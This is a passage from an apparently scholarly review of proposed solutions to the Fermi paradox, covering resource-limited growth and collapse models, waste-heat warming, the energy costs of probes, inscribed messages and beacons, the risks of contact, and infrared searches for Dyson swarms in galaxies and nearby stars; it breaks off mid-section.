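This conclusion allows for civilisations that have always grown slowly, that grew quickly and then slowed down, or that collapsed and survive in smaller numbers. A civilisation might also have settled the whole Galaxy and then died out, leaving ruins that nobody has found.

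The new argument is still not a proof. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that alien probes between one and ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt unnoticed. A fast-growing civilisation that started recently would also not have had time to reach us.

### Evidence from human societies

Hart expected other species to spread through the Galaxy as people have spread across Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum replied that human history is a poor basis for expecting endless growth. Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a steady rate, so our use of its resources cannot grow forever. Some societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not expanded exponentially, though they are as intelligent as any other people. World population growth is also slowing.

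These examples show that an intelligent species need not grow quickly, but they are weaker evidence that fast growth leads to collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum's main example of a collapse is Easter Island. Following Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse*, they wrote that the islanders had used up their resources and that this had caused or worsened a large fall in population.

Later research has made this example doubtful. In 2024, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the genomes of 15 past islanders showed no sign of a population crash in the 1600s, when the collapse had supposedly happened. The same year, Davis and colleagues mapped the island's rock gardens from satellite images and estimated in *Science Advances* that they could have fed only about 4,000 people, so the population may never have been much larger. The island did lose its palm forest, but its best-documented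 population crash came in the 1860s, when slave raids from Peru and epidemics killed or removed most of the islanders.

Haqq-Misra and Baum also argued that, because unsustainable growth might be the reason we see no aliens, the silence makes it somewhat more likely that humanity needs to slow its growth to avoid collapse. How much more likely depends on how well other explanations account for the silence. Haqq-Misra and Baum accepted that the danger might begin only after a civilisation has filled its solar system, and that humanity could still settle other stars if it grew slowly.

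### What the explanation has to show

Wright and colleagues agree that exponential growth must end. In their 2014 paper, they ask anyone who uses this to explain the empty Galaxy to provide three things:

- **A mechanism.** It should be clear why fast growth leads to collapse and not merely to slower growth. Many human societies have collapsed without permanently stopping the growth of humanity as a whole.
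- **A reason why settlement stops too.** A galaxy could fill up with societies that each use a steady amount of energy.
- **A reason why it happens everywhere.** The mechanism must affect every species, and every colony of each species, throughout the Galaxy's history. Otherwise, the explanation commits the monocultural fallacy.

The second requirement is especially hard to meet, because in Wright and colleagues' slow settlement model each colony needs to send only one ship every 10,000 years. They compare this settlement to the first human migrations out of Africa. Tribes on foot could not share one government or economy, so a tribe that ruined its land did not stop the others from moving on.

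Colonies would also protect a species from disasters at home. Once a colony on the Moon or Mars can support itself, its people can survive a war or a ruined climate on the home planet and later resettle it. With colonies around other stars, the species could survive a disaster that destroyed a whole solar system.

A simple calculation shows how severe the collapses would have to be. Suppose that a colony lasts *L* years, launches a ship every *T* years, and that a share *s* of its ships found lasting colonies. The average number of new colonies it founds is

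*n* = *sL* / *T*

Settlement can continue as long as *n*, the average number of new colonies each colony successfully founds, is above 1. If each colony launches a ship every 10,000 years and half the ships succeed, colonies must last more than 20,000 years on average. At the same success rate, colonies that launched a ship every 100 years would need to last only a little more than 200 years.

### How energy use heats a planet

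Waste heat is the clearest physical mechanism that could stop growth. It warms Earth very little now. Averaged over the planet's surface, humanity's energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7.

To find how much more it would warm a planet as energy use grew, Balbi and Lingam balanced the energy a planet absorbs against the energy it radiates. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming, Δ*T*, is

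Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1]

Here *T*₀ is the starting temperature, about 288 kelvin for Earth, and *Q* is the waste heat per square metre. *S* is the strength of the sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3.

Balbi and Lingam consider three amounts of warming. According to one set of ecological models, a rapid rise of 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could start losing its water to space. The table applies their formula to today's energy use.

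| Warming | Waste heat per square metre | Time at 2% growth | Time at 1% growth | Time at 0.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 watts | 320 years | 630 years | 6,200 years |
| 12 °C | 42 watts | 350 years | 700 years | 7,000 years |
| 42 °C | 172 watts | 420 years | 840 years | 8,400 years |

Exponential growth of 2% a year leaves only about a century between damage to ecosystems and the loss of the oceans. Balbi and Lingam also considered planets around other stars that start at the cold outer edge of the habitable zone, where they can absorb the most extra heat. With growth of at least 1% a year, these too became uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years.

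Solar power helps only for a while. Panels use light that already reaches the planet, so the only extra heat comes from light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. Perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as nuclear reactors supplying the same power. At 1% growth, this would delay each date in the table by about 120 years. Panels as reflective as the ground they covered would add no heat, but a growing civilisation would eventually cover the whole planet with them.

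### What the dates depend on

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, used a similar calculation to update von Hoerner's forecasts. He had assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year and warm Earth by 1 °C by about 2050. They found that growth had averaged about 2.6% a year since 1850 and 2% since 1975. Waste heat from sources other than sunlight would warm Earth by 12 °C by 2290 at the faster rate, or by 2370 at the slower one. Solar power would postpone this to 2330 or 2430, respectively.

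They also fitted a curve in which energy use levels off at about three times its present amount. This curve matched the historical data adequately, and waste heat never becomes a serious problem if energy use follows it. The data therefore show how soon humanity would reach the limit if growth continued, but not whether it is heading there.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra conclude that the sustainability solution is "a compelling possibility". Waste heat begins to matter at about 10¹⁶ watts, which is also the threshold for a Type I civilisation under one modern definition. They suggest that other civilisations may have avoided this level of energy use or failed to survive it.

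Mullan also helped set the three requirements in 2014, but his paper with Haqq-Misra does not meet the one about settlement. They calculate that 2.6% annual growth would require all the Galaxy's starlight by 4030, which is impossible because a civilisation cannot expand faster than light. But they accept that a civilisation whose population had stopped growing could spread through the Galaxy at any pace it chose.

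### Whether moving industry into space avoids the limit

Waste heat limits how much energy a civilisation can use on its planet, but not elsewhere. Balbi and Lingam therefore describe three possible outcomes. A civilisation may keep growing on its planet and die out, stop growing, or move its energy-intensive industry into space or onto lifeless worlds.

The last option works as long as most of the energy is used away from the home planet, because power sent down from orbit would still end up as heat on the ground. Even so, by Balbi and Lingam's formula, humanity could use about 80 times as much energy on Earth as it does now before waste heat warmed the planet by 1 °C.

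A civilisation would have to move its industry before the planet became too hot. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that it could take up to 100,000 years to make another planet habitable, and about as long to reach the nearest stars with chemical rockets. Neither would help a civilisation with only a few centuries left. Factories on airless moons or in orbit would not need a habitable planet, so a civilisation could build them much sooner. It might also gain time by blocking some of the sunlight that reaches its planet, although this would leave less light for solar power.

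Waste heat affects every civilisation that keeps increasing its energy use on a planet, whatever its culture. But it builds up gradually and predictably, so a civilisation would have centuries to respond. It also gives a growing civilisation a reason to move into space, which is the opposite of what the sustainability solution requires. Waste heat could explain the empty Galaxy only if civilisations almost always stopped growing or collapsed before they could live and work away from their home planet.

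### Burnout or deliberate levelling off

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism that depends on how people interact. They start from research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues showing that larger cities tend to have higher wages, more patents and more crime per person than smaller ones. Many of these quantities grow in proportion to *N*ᵝ, where *N* is the city's population and *β* is about 1.2, so they increase about 2.3 times when the population doubles. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of social contacts in larger cities.

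They describe a city's growth by

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*/*E*)*N*ᵝ − (*R*/*E*)*N*

where *Y* measures the resources that people produce, *R* is what each person needs and *E* is what it takes to add another person. When *β* is above 1 and the city has more than it needs to maintain itself, this behaves like the finite-time equation. The city runs short and collapses before the predicted date, unless some major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new period of growth.

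The time before the next crisis is roughly proportional to *N*^(1 − *β*), so larger populations need new innovations more often. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning humanity into one global city with the same problem. In what they call *asymptotic burnout*, a crisis would eventually arrive before anyone had found a way to avoid it, and civilisation would collapse.

A civilisation might instead recognise the danger and deliberately stop trying to grow before burnout, which Wong and Bartlett call *homeostatic awakening*. They give smaller examples of people changing course, such as the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the international moratorium on whaling. Both burnout and awakening would prevent galactic expansion, so they call burnout an "inevitable" barrier that civilisations must either meet or learn to avoid. However, they do not rule out a route to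 a Type III civilisation.

The equation gives less reason to expect an early burnout than this suggests. If *β* is 1.2 and everything else stays the same, the population must grow 100,000-fold before crises come ten times as often, which for humanity would mean about 800 trillion people. Wong and Bartlett think that interactions between machines could raise *β*, perhaps above 2, and crises would then multiply much faster. But they have no measurement of *β* for a global civilisation, with or without such machines.

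Recent history is also hard to reconcile with their account. If global communication made humanity behave like one enormous city, growth should have sped up as the network spread. Instead, population growth has slowed, and growth in energy use has not sped up.

In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object that findings about cities may not apply to civilisations. Even the pattern for cities varies. In Indian cities, for example, crime rises more slowly than population, with an average *β* of 0.87. They add that a civilisation contains many societies at different stages of growth, and those at earlier stages can learn from the crises of the others.

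Wong and Bartlett mention Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as cities that succumbed to crises. Jackson and Criado-Perez reply that these were local collapses, after which other societies took over much of the people's knowledge, culture and resources. When the western half of the Roman Empire fell, the eastern half continued and flourished. A single global civilisation would have no unaffected neighbour to take over, so past recoveries may make its prospects look better than they are. But a civilisation with independent colonies would have such neighbours.

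Burnout would not easily spread between stars, because messages would take years and colonies could not form one closely connected city. A civilisation that chose to stop growing could also still launch ships for other reasons. Wong and Bartlett accept, too, that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. Their mechanism is more specific than Haqq-Misra and Baum's, but it does not yet explain why settlement would stop everywhere.

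### A model of collapse and recovery

In 2026, Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis modelled what might happen if civilisations collapse but recover. In their paper, part of the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* series, they measure a civilisation's *duty cycle*, the share of its lifespan during which it is technologically active.

They applied the model to the ten scenarios that the series had already developed for Earth's next thousand years. Each civilisation starts with technology, *T*, at 1 and a stock of resources, *R*₀. For every year it is active, its technology and resources change as follows:

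*T* → *T* + *r*

*R* → *R* − *δ*

Here *r* is the yearly gain in technology and *δ* is the depletion rate, the amount of resources used each year. The civilisation collapses when its resources run out, or earlier if a disaster strikes, which has a fixed chance each year. In a collapse, it loses all its remaining resources and keeps only a share *c* of its technology. It is then inactive for some years, after which its resources return to a share *f*, the recovery fraction, of the original stock.

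Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times, with small random changes to most of the numbers. The table gives the main settings and the resulting duty cycles. The three marked "about" are estimates from the model's equations.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Stock restored | Years inactive | Yearly chance of disaster | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 10% | 100 | 0 | 0.38 |
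| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 20% | 60 | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Big Brother is Watching | 400 | 1.2 | 15% | 40 | 0.3% | about 0.6 |
| Wild West | 700 | 1.5 | 10% | 70 | 0.1% | about 0.6 |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 25% | 50 | 0.5% | about 0.8 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 35% | 70 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 35% | 70 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 80% | 20 | 0.05% | 0.99 |
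| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The lowest duty cycle, in Living with the Land, is easy to reproduce. The original stock lasts 600 / 2.5, or 240 years. After a century of inactivity, the civilisation gets back 60 units, which last 24 years before it collapses again. In a thousand years, it is active for 240 years and then for six spells of 24, or 384 years in total. If the pattern continued, the duty cycle would fall towards 24 / 124, or 0.19, because the long first spell would matter less and less.

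Seven of the scenarios collapsed in every run. Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. Golden Age and Out of Eden could not collapse, because Blanco and colleagues had set their depletion rate and chance of disaster to zero. Their perfect duty cycles therefore do not show that any civilisation could achieve resources that never run out.

Scarcity is also an assumption in the model. Living with the Land uses the least energy of the ten scenarios, and Blanco and colleagues describe it as a low-impact society, yet they gave it the highest depletion rate. Deus Ex Machina uses about 300,000 times as much energy, but its depletion rate is about half as high. The researchers chose most of the settings by reasoning from each scenario's story, and they say the values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation.

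### What makes the most difference

Blanco and colleagues then changed one setting at a time in the seven scenarios that always collapsed. The depletion rate and the recovery fraction usually had the largest effects, but in Sword of Damocles the chance of a disaster mattered most. In Living with the Land, raising the recovery fraction from 10% to 80% would increase the duty cycle from 0.38 to about 0.70. With a depletion rate below 0.6, the original stock would last the whole thousand years and the civilisation would never collapse.

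They connect these settings to practical measures. A society could reduce depletion by recycling and using renewable energy, and improve its recovery by preserving what survivors would need. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic, for example, stores more than a million seed samples.

The ranking depends partly on the ranges they tested, since they varied the depletion rate 25-fold but the recovery fraction only eightfold. It also depends on the model's assumption that technology never affects resources, which means the amount of technology that survives a collapse makes almost no difference to the duty cycle. In reality, better technology could open up new supplies, as Blanco and colleagues acknowledge, or use the old ones faster.

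They suggest that low duty cycles may help to explain why we have detected nobody, but the effect in their model is too small to explain this alone. If every civilisation had a duty cycle of 0.38, about 380 out of 1,000 existing civilisations would be active at a given time. Even at 0.19, 190 would be active. Intermittent activity could explain the silence only if there were few civilisations, or if most of the active ones were hard to detect.

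### Whether collapse would prevent settlement

The model does not include the settlement of space, so it cannot show directly whether repeated collapses would stop a civilisation from launching colony ships. Its equations do suggest one way this could happen. If active spells last *a* years on average, technology after many collapses reaches an average peak of

*ra* / (1 − *c*)

In Living with the Land, *r* is 0.006, *a* is 24 and *c* is 0.2, so the peak is 0.18 times the starting level. The peak would be about 0.8 times the starting level in Ouroboros and below that in the other five scenarios that always collapse. A civilisation that could never regain its original technology would be unlikely to build starships.

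This result assumes that people rebuild technology no faster than they first developed it. Survivors with libraries and old machines to copy might recover much faster. A civilisation might also found a colony before its first collapse, since its original stock of resources would last more than 600 years in Ouroboros and nearly 700 in Deus Ex Machina. A self-sufficient colony would not have to wait for the home planet to recover before sending out its own ships.

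## From 2010: what scarcity or plenty implies about contact

In April 2010, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a television series that communicating with other civilisations could be "too risky". Associated Press' *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010) reports that he compared a visit by aliens to Columbus's arrival in the Americas, which went badly for the people already living there. Discover quotes him as saying that the visitors might live in massive ships, having used up their home planet's resources.

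The astronomer Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute in California disagreed. She said that anyone able to reach us would have technology so good that they would not need slaves, food or other planets, and would come only to explore. Her argument relies on the idea that a mature civilisation no longer runs short of resources.

### What raiders could carry home

An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

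*E* = ½*mv*²

Launching cargo at a tenth of light speed takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, assuming no energy is wasted. Humanity's annual energy use, 6 × 10²⁰ joules, would therefore launch only about 1,300 tonnes. A large container ship carries more than a hundred times as much. If stopping the cargo takes as much energy as launching it, the total falls to about 670 tonnes.

Shipping ordinary materials between stars would make little sense, because the energy needed to launch one kilogram of water would desalinate about 36 million tonnes of seawater at home. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, concludes that neither conquest nor the extraction of materials is likely to justify transport between stars.

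Slower transport takes much less energy. At 20 kilometres a second, a kilogram has about 2 × 10⁸ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy in five kilograms of oil. A civilisation using the Sun's whole output could accelerate an Earth's mass of cargo to that speed in about five weeks. But a journey of ten light years would take 150,000 years, and the civilisation could get the same elements much sooner from its own asteroids, moons and planets. Only a very patient civilisation that had used up its own system and wanted all its matter in one place would have a reason to transport material this way.

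### What settlers could use on the spot

Settlers would not have to carry anything home. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed and stopping it again would take at least 9 × 10²⁰ joules, which a star like the Sun gives off in about two millionths of a second. The colonists would have a new star's energy to use, even if the people who launched the ship got nothing back.

Hawking's nomads would be settlers of a sort. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking*, he thought they would use the material of each new planet to build more ships and move on. They would have no home planet, so the resources needed to carry cargo back to one would not deter them. Scientific American's *Alien horror* counters that looking after a home planet takes fewer resources than finding a new one, and that Earth's living things would probably not suit visitors. The first objection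 does not apply to a civilisation that has already ruined its planet, and the second would not matter to machines or to beings who lived in ships.

Nomads would have little reason to start with Earth, though. Lifting a kilogram off Earth and out of its gravity takes about 63 million joules, compared with about 20 joules for an asteroid ten kilometres across. They could build many ships from asteroids and comets before they needed a planet. This would protect us only if they stopped there, because if they kept expanding the fleet, they would eventually want the planets and the sunlight too.

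So Tarter's reply answers the worry about raiders but not the one about settlers. A civilisation that needed nothing might also settle here to stop a rival from claiming the Sun first.

### Sending a probe or a package

Sending a probe out of curiosity takes much less energy than settling. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical civilisation that lasts a billion years and at some point passes within 100 light years of the Sun. With large space telescopes, it could have seen at any time in the last two billion years that Earth's atmosphere contained oxygen and that the planet probably had life. A ship travelling at 1% of light speed would take 10,000 years to cover 100 light years. Getting a one-tonne probe up to that speed and stopping it at the end would take about as much energy as humanity uses in eight minutes.

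A civilisation might still decide against sending probes everywhere. Corbet doubts that visiting many thousands of small, dim stars would teach it much new, and points out that a vast number of intelligent machines might become dangerous to their makers. A living planet would probably be more interesting than most of those stars, so the first reason applies less to visiting Earth than to visiting a typical system.

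A probe can also carry a message. In *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization*, Rose and Wright (2004) say that earlier researchers preferred radio because they assumed the sender was in a hurry. Rose and Wright calculated how much energy a patient sender could save by writing the message on an object and sending it to the recipient. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, but an object arrives whole however far it travels.

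The object would be about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as efficient as radio sent 10,000 light years between two 305-metre dishes, the size of the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. According to Rose's *Cosmic Communications*, shielding and braking reduce this advantage to a factor of about 100 million. At that distance, radio is better for any message shorter than about 10¹⁴ bits, roughly the amount of text in the Library of Congress.

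*Message in a bottle* (Sullivan, 2004) describes a larger example. All the written and electronic information then on Earth, estimated at about 10¹⁹ bits, would fit into one gram of material. The sender would need a 10-tonne package to protect, launch and stop that gram. It would travel at a thousandth of light speed and take ten million years to cover 10,000 light years.

Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, think most of the shielding is unnecessary. Cosmic rays would disturb only about one atom in a million over a million years, so they would rather spend the weight on spare copies of the data. If launching and braking each take the full kinetic energy, the number of bits sent per joule is

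*S* / *v*²

where *S* is the number of bits stored in each kilogram and *v* is the speed in metres per second. With 10²⁶ bits per kilogram and a tenth of light speed, this comes to about 10¹¹ bits per joule. Travelling ten times more slowly makes the message a hundred times as efficient. To match the faster probe over the distance to the nearest star, an X-ray laser would need a transmitter and a receiver each a kilometre across.

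An object has another advantage for a sender who does not know when anyone will be listening. As *The Search for Technosignatures* notes, someone could find it millions of years after it arrived. But the finder would have to recognise it, and *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2021) argues that making an object stand out from its surroundings takes extra energy. It also argues that the advantage of inscribed matter holds only for messages with a lot of information. A sender who only wants to say "we are here" would do better with radio or light.

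Sullivan also questions whether other civilisations would choose a medium by its energy per bit, and Rose accepts that the comparison is irrelevant if energy is not a constraint. We might therefore expect inscribed objects from a civilisation that is patient, has a great deal to say and must limit its energy use.

### A beacon built to a budget

A transmitter meant to attract attention is called a beacon. Many searches have assumed that its builders would make it easy to find by transmitting steadily. Benford, Benford and Benford (2008), in *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons*, instead asked what humanity would build if it had to worry about the price. In the simplest version of their calculation, the cost is

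*C* = *aA* + *pP*

where *A* is the area of the antenna, *P* is the transmitter's power, and *a* and *p* are their prices per square metre and per watt. The strength of the signal at a given distance and frequency depends on *A* × *P*, so a builder can replace power with antenna or the other way round. The total is lowest when the builder spends the same amount on each.

At $1,000 per square metre and $3 per watt, one of their beacons would need about two square kilometres of antenna and 0.7 billion watts, and would cost about four billion dollars. Its beam would be as bright as a transmitter of 10¹⁷ watts shining in all directions. But it would be only about a fortieth as wide as the full Moon looks from Earth, so the beacon would have to sweep across the sky like a lighthouse. The share of time it spends on any one spot is

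*θ*² / (16*F*)

where *θ* is the width of the beam in radians and *F* is the fraction of the sky that it covers. For a beam of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ radians and the tenth of the sky around the Milky Way, each star would receive 1.2 seconds of signal a year. An astronomer who pointed a telescope at the beacon for 200 seconds would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of catching it.

A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Searching for Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008), explains why a short signal makes sense for the sender. If a transmitter divided its time among 600 targets, each would get a six-hundredth of that time, but the signal would be only about 25 times harder to detect. The sender might have many motives that don't depend on a shortage of resources, such as pride, a religious message, a call for help or a last record of a dying civilisation.

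Benford and colleagues also consider what they call the Altruistic Alien argument, that a kind civilisation with almost unlimited resources would transmit without caring about the cost. They reply that such a civilisation could easily make itself obvious, and we see no obvious signal. They add that even a society with large numbers of self-copying machines must choose how to use them.

A society that has to choose how to use its resources can still be generous if doing so takes few of them. If a transmitter sent 10¹⁹ watts in all directions, a receiver five kilometres across could detect it about 6,000 light years away, according to Benford and colleagues' figures for a beam of that brightness. Humanity would need 500,000 times its present energy use to run such a beacon. A civilisation with the Sun's whole output would need one part in 40 million of its supply, so the energy required would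 hardly stop it if it wanted everyone to notice it. The absence of obvious beacons is therefore evidence against rich civilisations that want to be heard, but not against rich ones that do not care whether they are heard.

Researchers who start from a limited budget propose different signals. Apai, Lin and Wagner (2026), in *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project*, propose many simple lasers that flash for about a millionth to a thousandth of a second. A laser near a star has to compete with the star's light, so they suggest sending the lasers out of the system, as humanity has done with the Voyager probes. They calculate that a one-metre telescope could detect such a beacon from about 65 light years away after a week of observing. Most sky surveys use exposures of seconds or longer, in which the flashes would look like a faint, steady source. Borisenko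 also expects a laser, but one that shines for about a day roughly every ten years.

The table compares the forms of contact at a distance of 50 light years. It includes the energy for braking but no losses, and each beacon runs for a year.

| Form of contact | Energy in joules | How long humanity takes to use as much | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-tonne colony ship at 10% of light speed | 9 × 10²⁰ | 18 months | 500 years |
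| One-tonne probe at 1% of light speed | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 8 minutes | 5,000 years |
| 10-tonne inscribed package at 0.1% of light speed | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 47 seconds | 50,000 years |
| Sweeping radio beacon | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 19 minutes | 50 years |
| Laser beacon aimed at one star | 1.3 × 10¹³ | Less than a second | 50 years |

One colony ship would use as much energy as the radio beacon would in about 41,000 years. A civilisation short of energy that only wanted others to know it existed would therefore have no reason to visit them.

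### When knowledge is the scarce good

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov thinks that civilisations become more eager to communicate after a singularity because they run short of knowledge. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, he uses "singularity" to mean a pile-up of crises. He lists 19 turning points since the origin of life, including the Cambrian explosion and the arrival of computers, and finds that each gap between them is shorter than the last by a roughly constant factor. The gaps would shrink to nothing around 2004, give or take 15 years, so he expects the pattern to break down in the first half of this century.

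His argument then has four steps:

1. A civilisation survives the crises only if it learns to restrain violence and consumption, and this restraint also shapes how it treats others.
2. It has too little time and too few resources to expand into space during the crises, so it has to live on roughly a planet's supply of energy.
3. Science slows down because each discovery costs more than the last. The public loses interest, funding falls and discoveries become rarer still.
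4. Messages from other civilisations become the best source of new knowledge, so it listens for them, sends its own and passes on everything it receives.

Panov calls the result a "galactic cultural field", in which messages could preserve the history and art of millions of civilisations, including many that no longer exist. He expects physics and mathematics to play a small part, because any civilisation able to join would already know them. With limited energy, civilisations would use very narrow beams, so a newcomer like us might detect no signals even if the Galaxy were full of them.

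The first premise is weak. The turning points depend on which events Panov chose to count, and a civilisation could restrain violence among its own members without caring about anyone else. He points out that space agencies sterilise probes bound for Mars and that NASA destroyed its Galileo spacecraft in Jupiter's atmosphere to protect possible life on the moon Europa. These examples show restraint towards possible life elsewhere, but they required little sacrifice.

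The second premise covers only the period of crisis. Panov accepts that nobody can predict whether a civilisation would expand long after it, and a society that had survived for 100,000 years would have had plenty of time to build power stations in space.

Panov sees no serious reason to think that science will run out of things to discover, and bases his argument mainly on rising costs and public pessimism. Bostrom's concept of technological maturity offers a better reason. A civilisation close to the limits of technology might have few important discoveries left to make, but however much energy it had, it could not work out another planet's history, music or religion from the laws of physics, and would have to learn these from someone else. A civilisation rich in everything else might therefore value contact most, if it was still curious.

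The step from wanting knowledge to sending it is the most doubtful. A civilisation that needs knowledge gains by listening, but it gains nothing from sending a message until a reply arrives, perhaps centuries later. If every civilisation reasoned this way, they would all listen and none would transmit. Panov relies on kindness to solve this, so his conclusion depends mostly on the first premise. He accepts that the whole scenario may be wrong, and that some civilisations might turn to artificial intelligence instead of contact.

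### Why plenty guarantees neither goodwill nor interest

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, classed the possible outcomes of contact as beneficial, neutral or harmful. They gave no probabilities, and warned that a long list of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. They argued that a civilisation able to reach us would almost certainly be stronger than we are, so the outcome would depend mainly on what it wanted.

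They found the sustainability solution, Haqq-Misra and Baum's idea that civilisations cannot keep growing fast, somewhat reassuring. If it is right, a civilisation old enough to meet us has probably learned to limit its use of resources and has less need of ours. But they also described a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it can without collapsing. It would be sustainable but would still use up whatever it found, including Earth.

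A visitor with no need of resources could still have selfish reasons to come. It might want to spread a religion, remove possible rivals or keep us for entertainment, as people keep sea lions.

An unselfish civilisation could be dangerous too. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation "universalist" if it values the same things equally wherever they occur. One that wanted as many lives as possible might destroy us to support more lives with our resources. It could meet all its own members' needs and still be short of resources, because its moral goal would have no upper limit. A universalist civilisation with a more modest goal might attack us to protect other species if it saw how fast we were changing our planet and took us for a future threat.

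An advanced civilisation could harm us without meaning to. Visitors could bring a disease or an invasive species, although their biology might be too different from ours for either to spread here. The civilisation could also lose control of its self-copying probes or artificial intelligence. Even a message could do harm if people used it to build something dangerous, or if contact with a far more advanced culture demoralised them.

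Plenty could also make a civilisation uninterested in us. Baum and colleagues suggest that it might find all the meaning it wanted on its own planet, or hear our broadcasts and not bother to reply. If it did visit, we might be as unaware of it as a sea anemone is of a diver photographing it. But a civilisation that chose to help might tell us how to cure diseases or avoid disasters, and sending that advice by radio would use very few of its resources.

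Whether a civilisation is short of resources is therefore a better guide to how it might make contact than to how it would treat us. The table shows the form of contact each combination suggests. "Unconstrained" means the civilisation has everything it wants, which may not last if its wants grow.

| | Expansive | Not expansive |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | Settlers or machines that use stars and planets on the spot. They would be dangerous to anyone in their way, even without hostility. | Brief, narrow signals or inscribed objects, if it makes contact at all. It might listen much more than it sends. |
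| **Unconstrained** | Probes or settlers that come out of curiosity, for safety, to spread a belief or to keep rivals out. They might help, ignore or harm us. | Silence, unless it wants others to notice it. With a star's output, it could then run a steady beacon that many systems could detect. |

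## From 2014: what searches for large energy users have found

Any civilisation that uses energy gives off heat, even if it chooses not to transmit. Since 2014, astronomers have looked for that heat in about 100,000 galaxies and around some five million nearby stars. They have not confirmed any civilisation, and most of their best-known candidates now look like ordinary stars with distant galaxies behind them.

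### How the test works

These searches follow Dyson's idea that captured starlight comes back as infrared. Wright and colleagues describe this with an energy balance:

captured starlight + energy from other sources = waste heat + energy that leaves in other forms

If a civilisation uses starlight for energy and turns nearly all of it into heat, the missing visible light should match the extra infrared. Dyson suggested looking at about 10 micrometres, but material at 100 kelvin radiates most strongly at about 29 micrometres.

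Starting in 2010, NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) mapped the whole sky at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. It was about a thousand times as sensitive as the satellite used in earlier searches, which had found only a few weak candidates.

Because natural dust glows in the infrared too, an infrared excess gives only an upper limit on a civilisation's energy use.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

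Wright and colleagues began with galaxies, in a survey called Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies (G-HAT). If Hart was right that a spacefaring species soon fills its galaxy, most galaxies should be either empty or full, but if he was wrong, the Milky Way might contain many civilisations that each use a single star. They recommended searching for both galaxy-wide and single-star civilisations.

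The researchers selected 202,851 WISE sources that looked too wide to be single stars, then removed faulty detections, crowded regions and objects with the colours of stars. They inspected images of the remaining 75,846 and published a catalogue of the 563 reddest. Among the roughly 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve, none turned more than 85% of its starlight into heat at 100 to 600 kelvin. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat. One of these is Arp 220, a well-known merging galaxy.

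Finding none in 100,000 means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three such galaxies in 100,000 contain a civilisation above the 85% level. Wright and colleagues called their limit "zeroth-order" because they had not yet subtracted the heat from natural dust or counted the galaxies precisely.

The survey is much less informative about partial use. Enclosing a tenth of the stars in a galaxy like ours would take ten billion Dyson swarms, but in a dusty galaxy the survey could not have distinguished their heat from the glow of the dust. Elliptical galaxies often contain little dust, so waste heat equal to a few per cent of their starlight would stand out. But the survey looked for the reddest objects, and its colour cuts removed many elliptical galaxies early on.

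The absence of nearby galaxies filled by a civilisation is also weak evidence against very aggressive expansion. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* argues that a civilisation able to fill a galaxy could probably leave it as well. If about one in ten did so, astronomers would have to search to cosmological distances before they could expect to see even one, in nearly all of the paper's scenarios. A survey of nearby galaxies would therefore find nothing even if such civilisations existed.

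### Seven candidates among five million stars

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson swarms around individual stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined WISE data with a near-infrared survey and distances from the European satellite Gaia. They calculated how 265 types of normal star would look if surrounded by swarms of different sizes and temperatures. In each of their 220,745 models, the swarm captured at least 10% of the star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 700 kelvin.

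They then compared these models with real stars within about 1,000 light years of the Sun. The table shows how many stars were left after each step.

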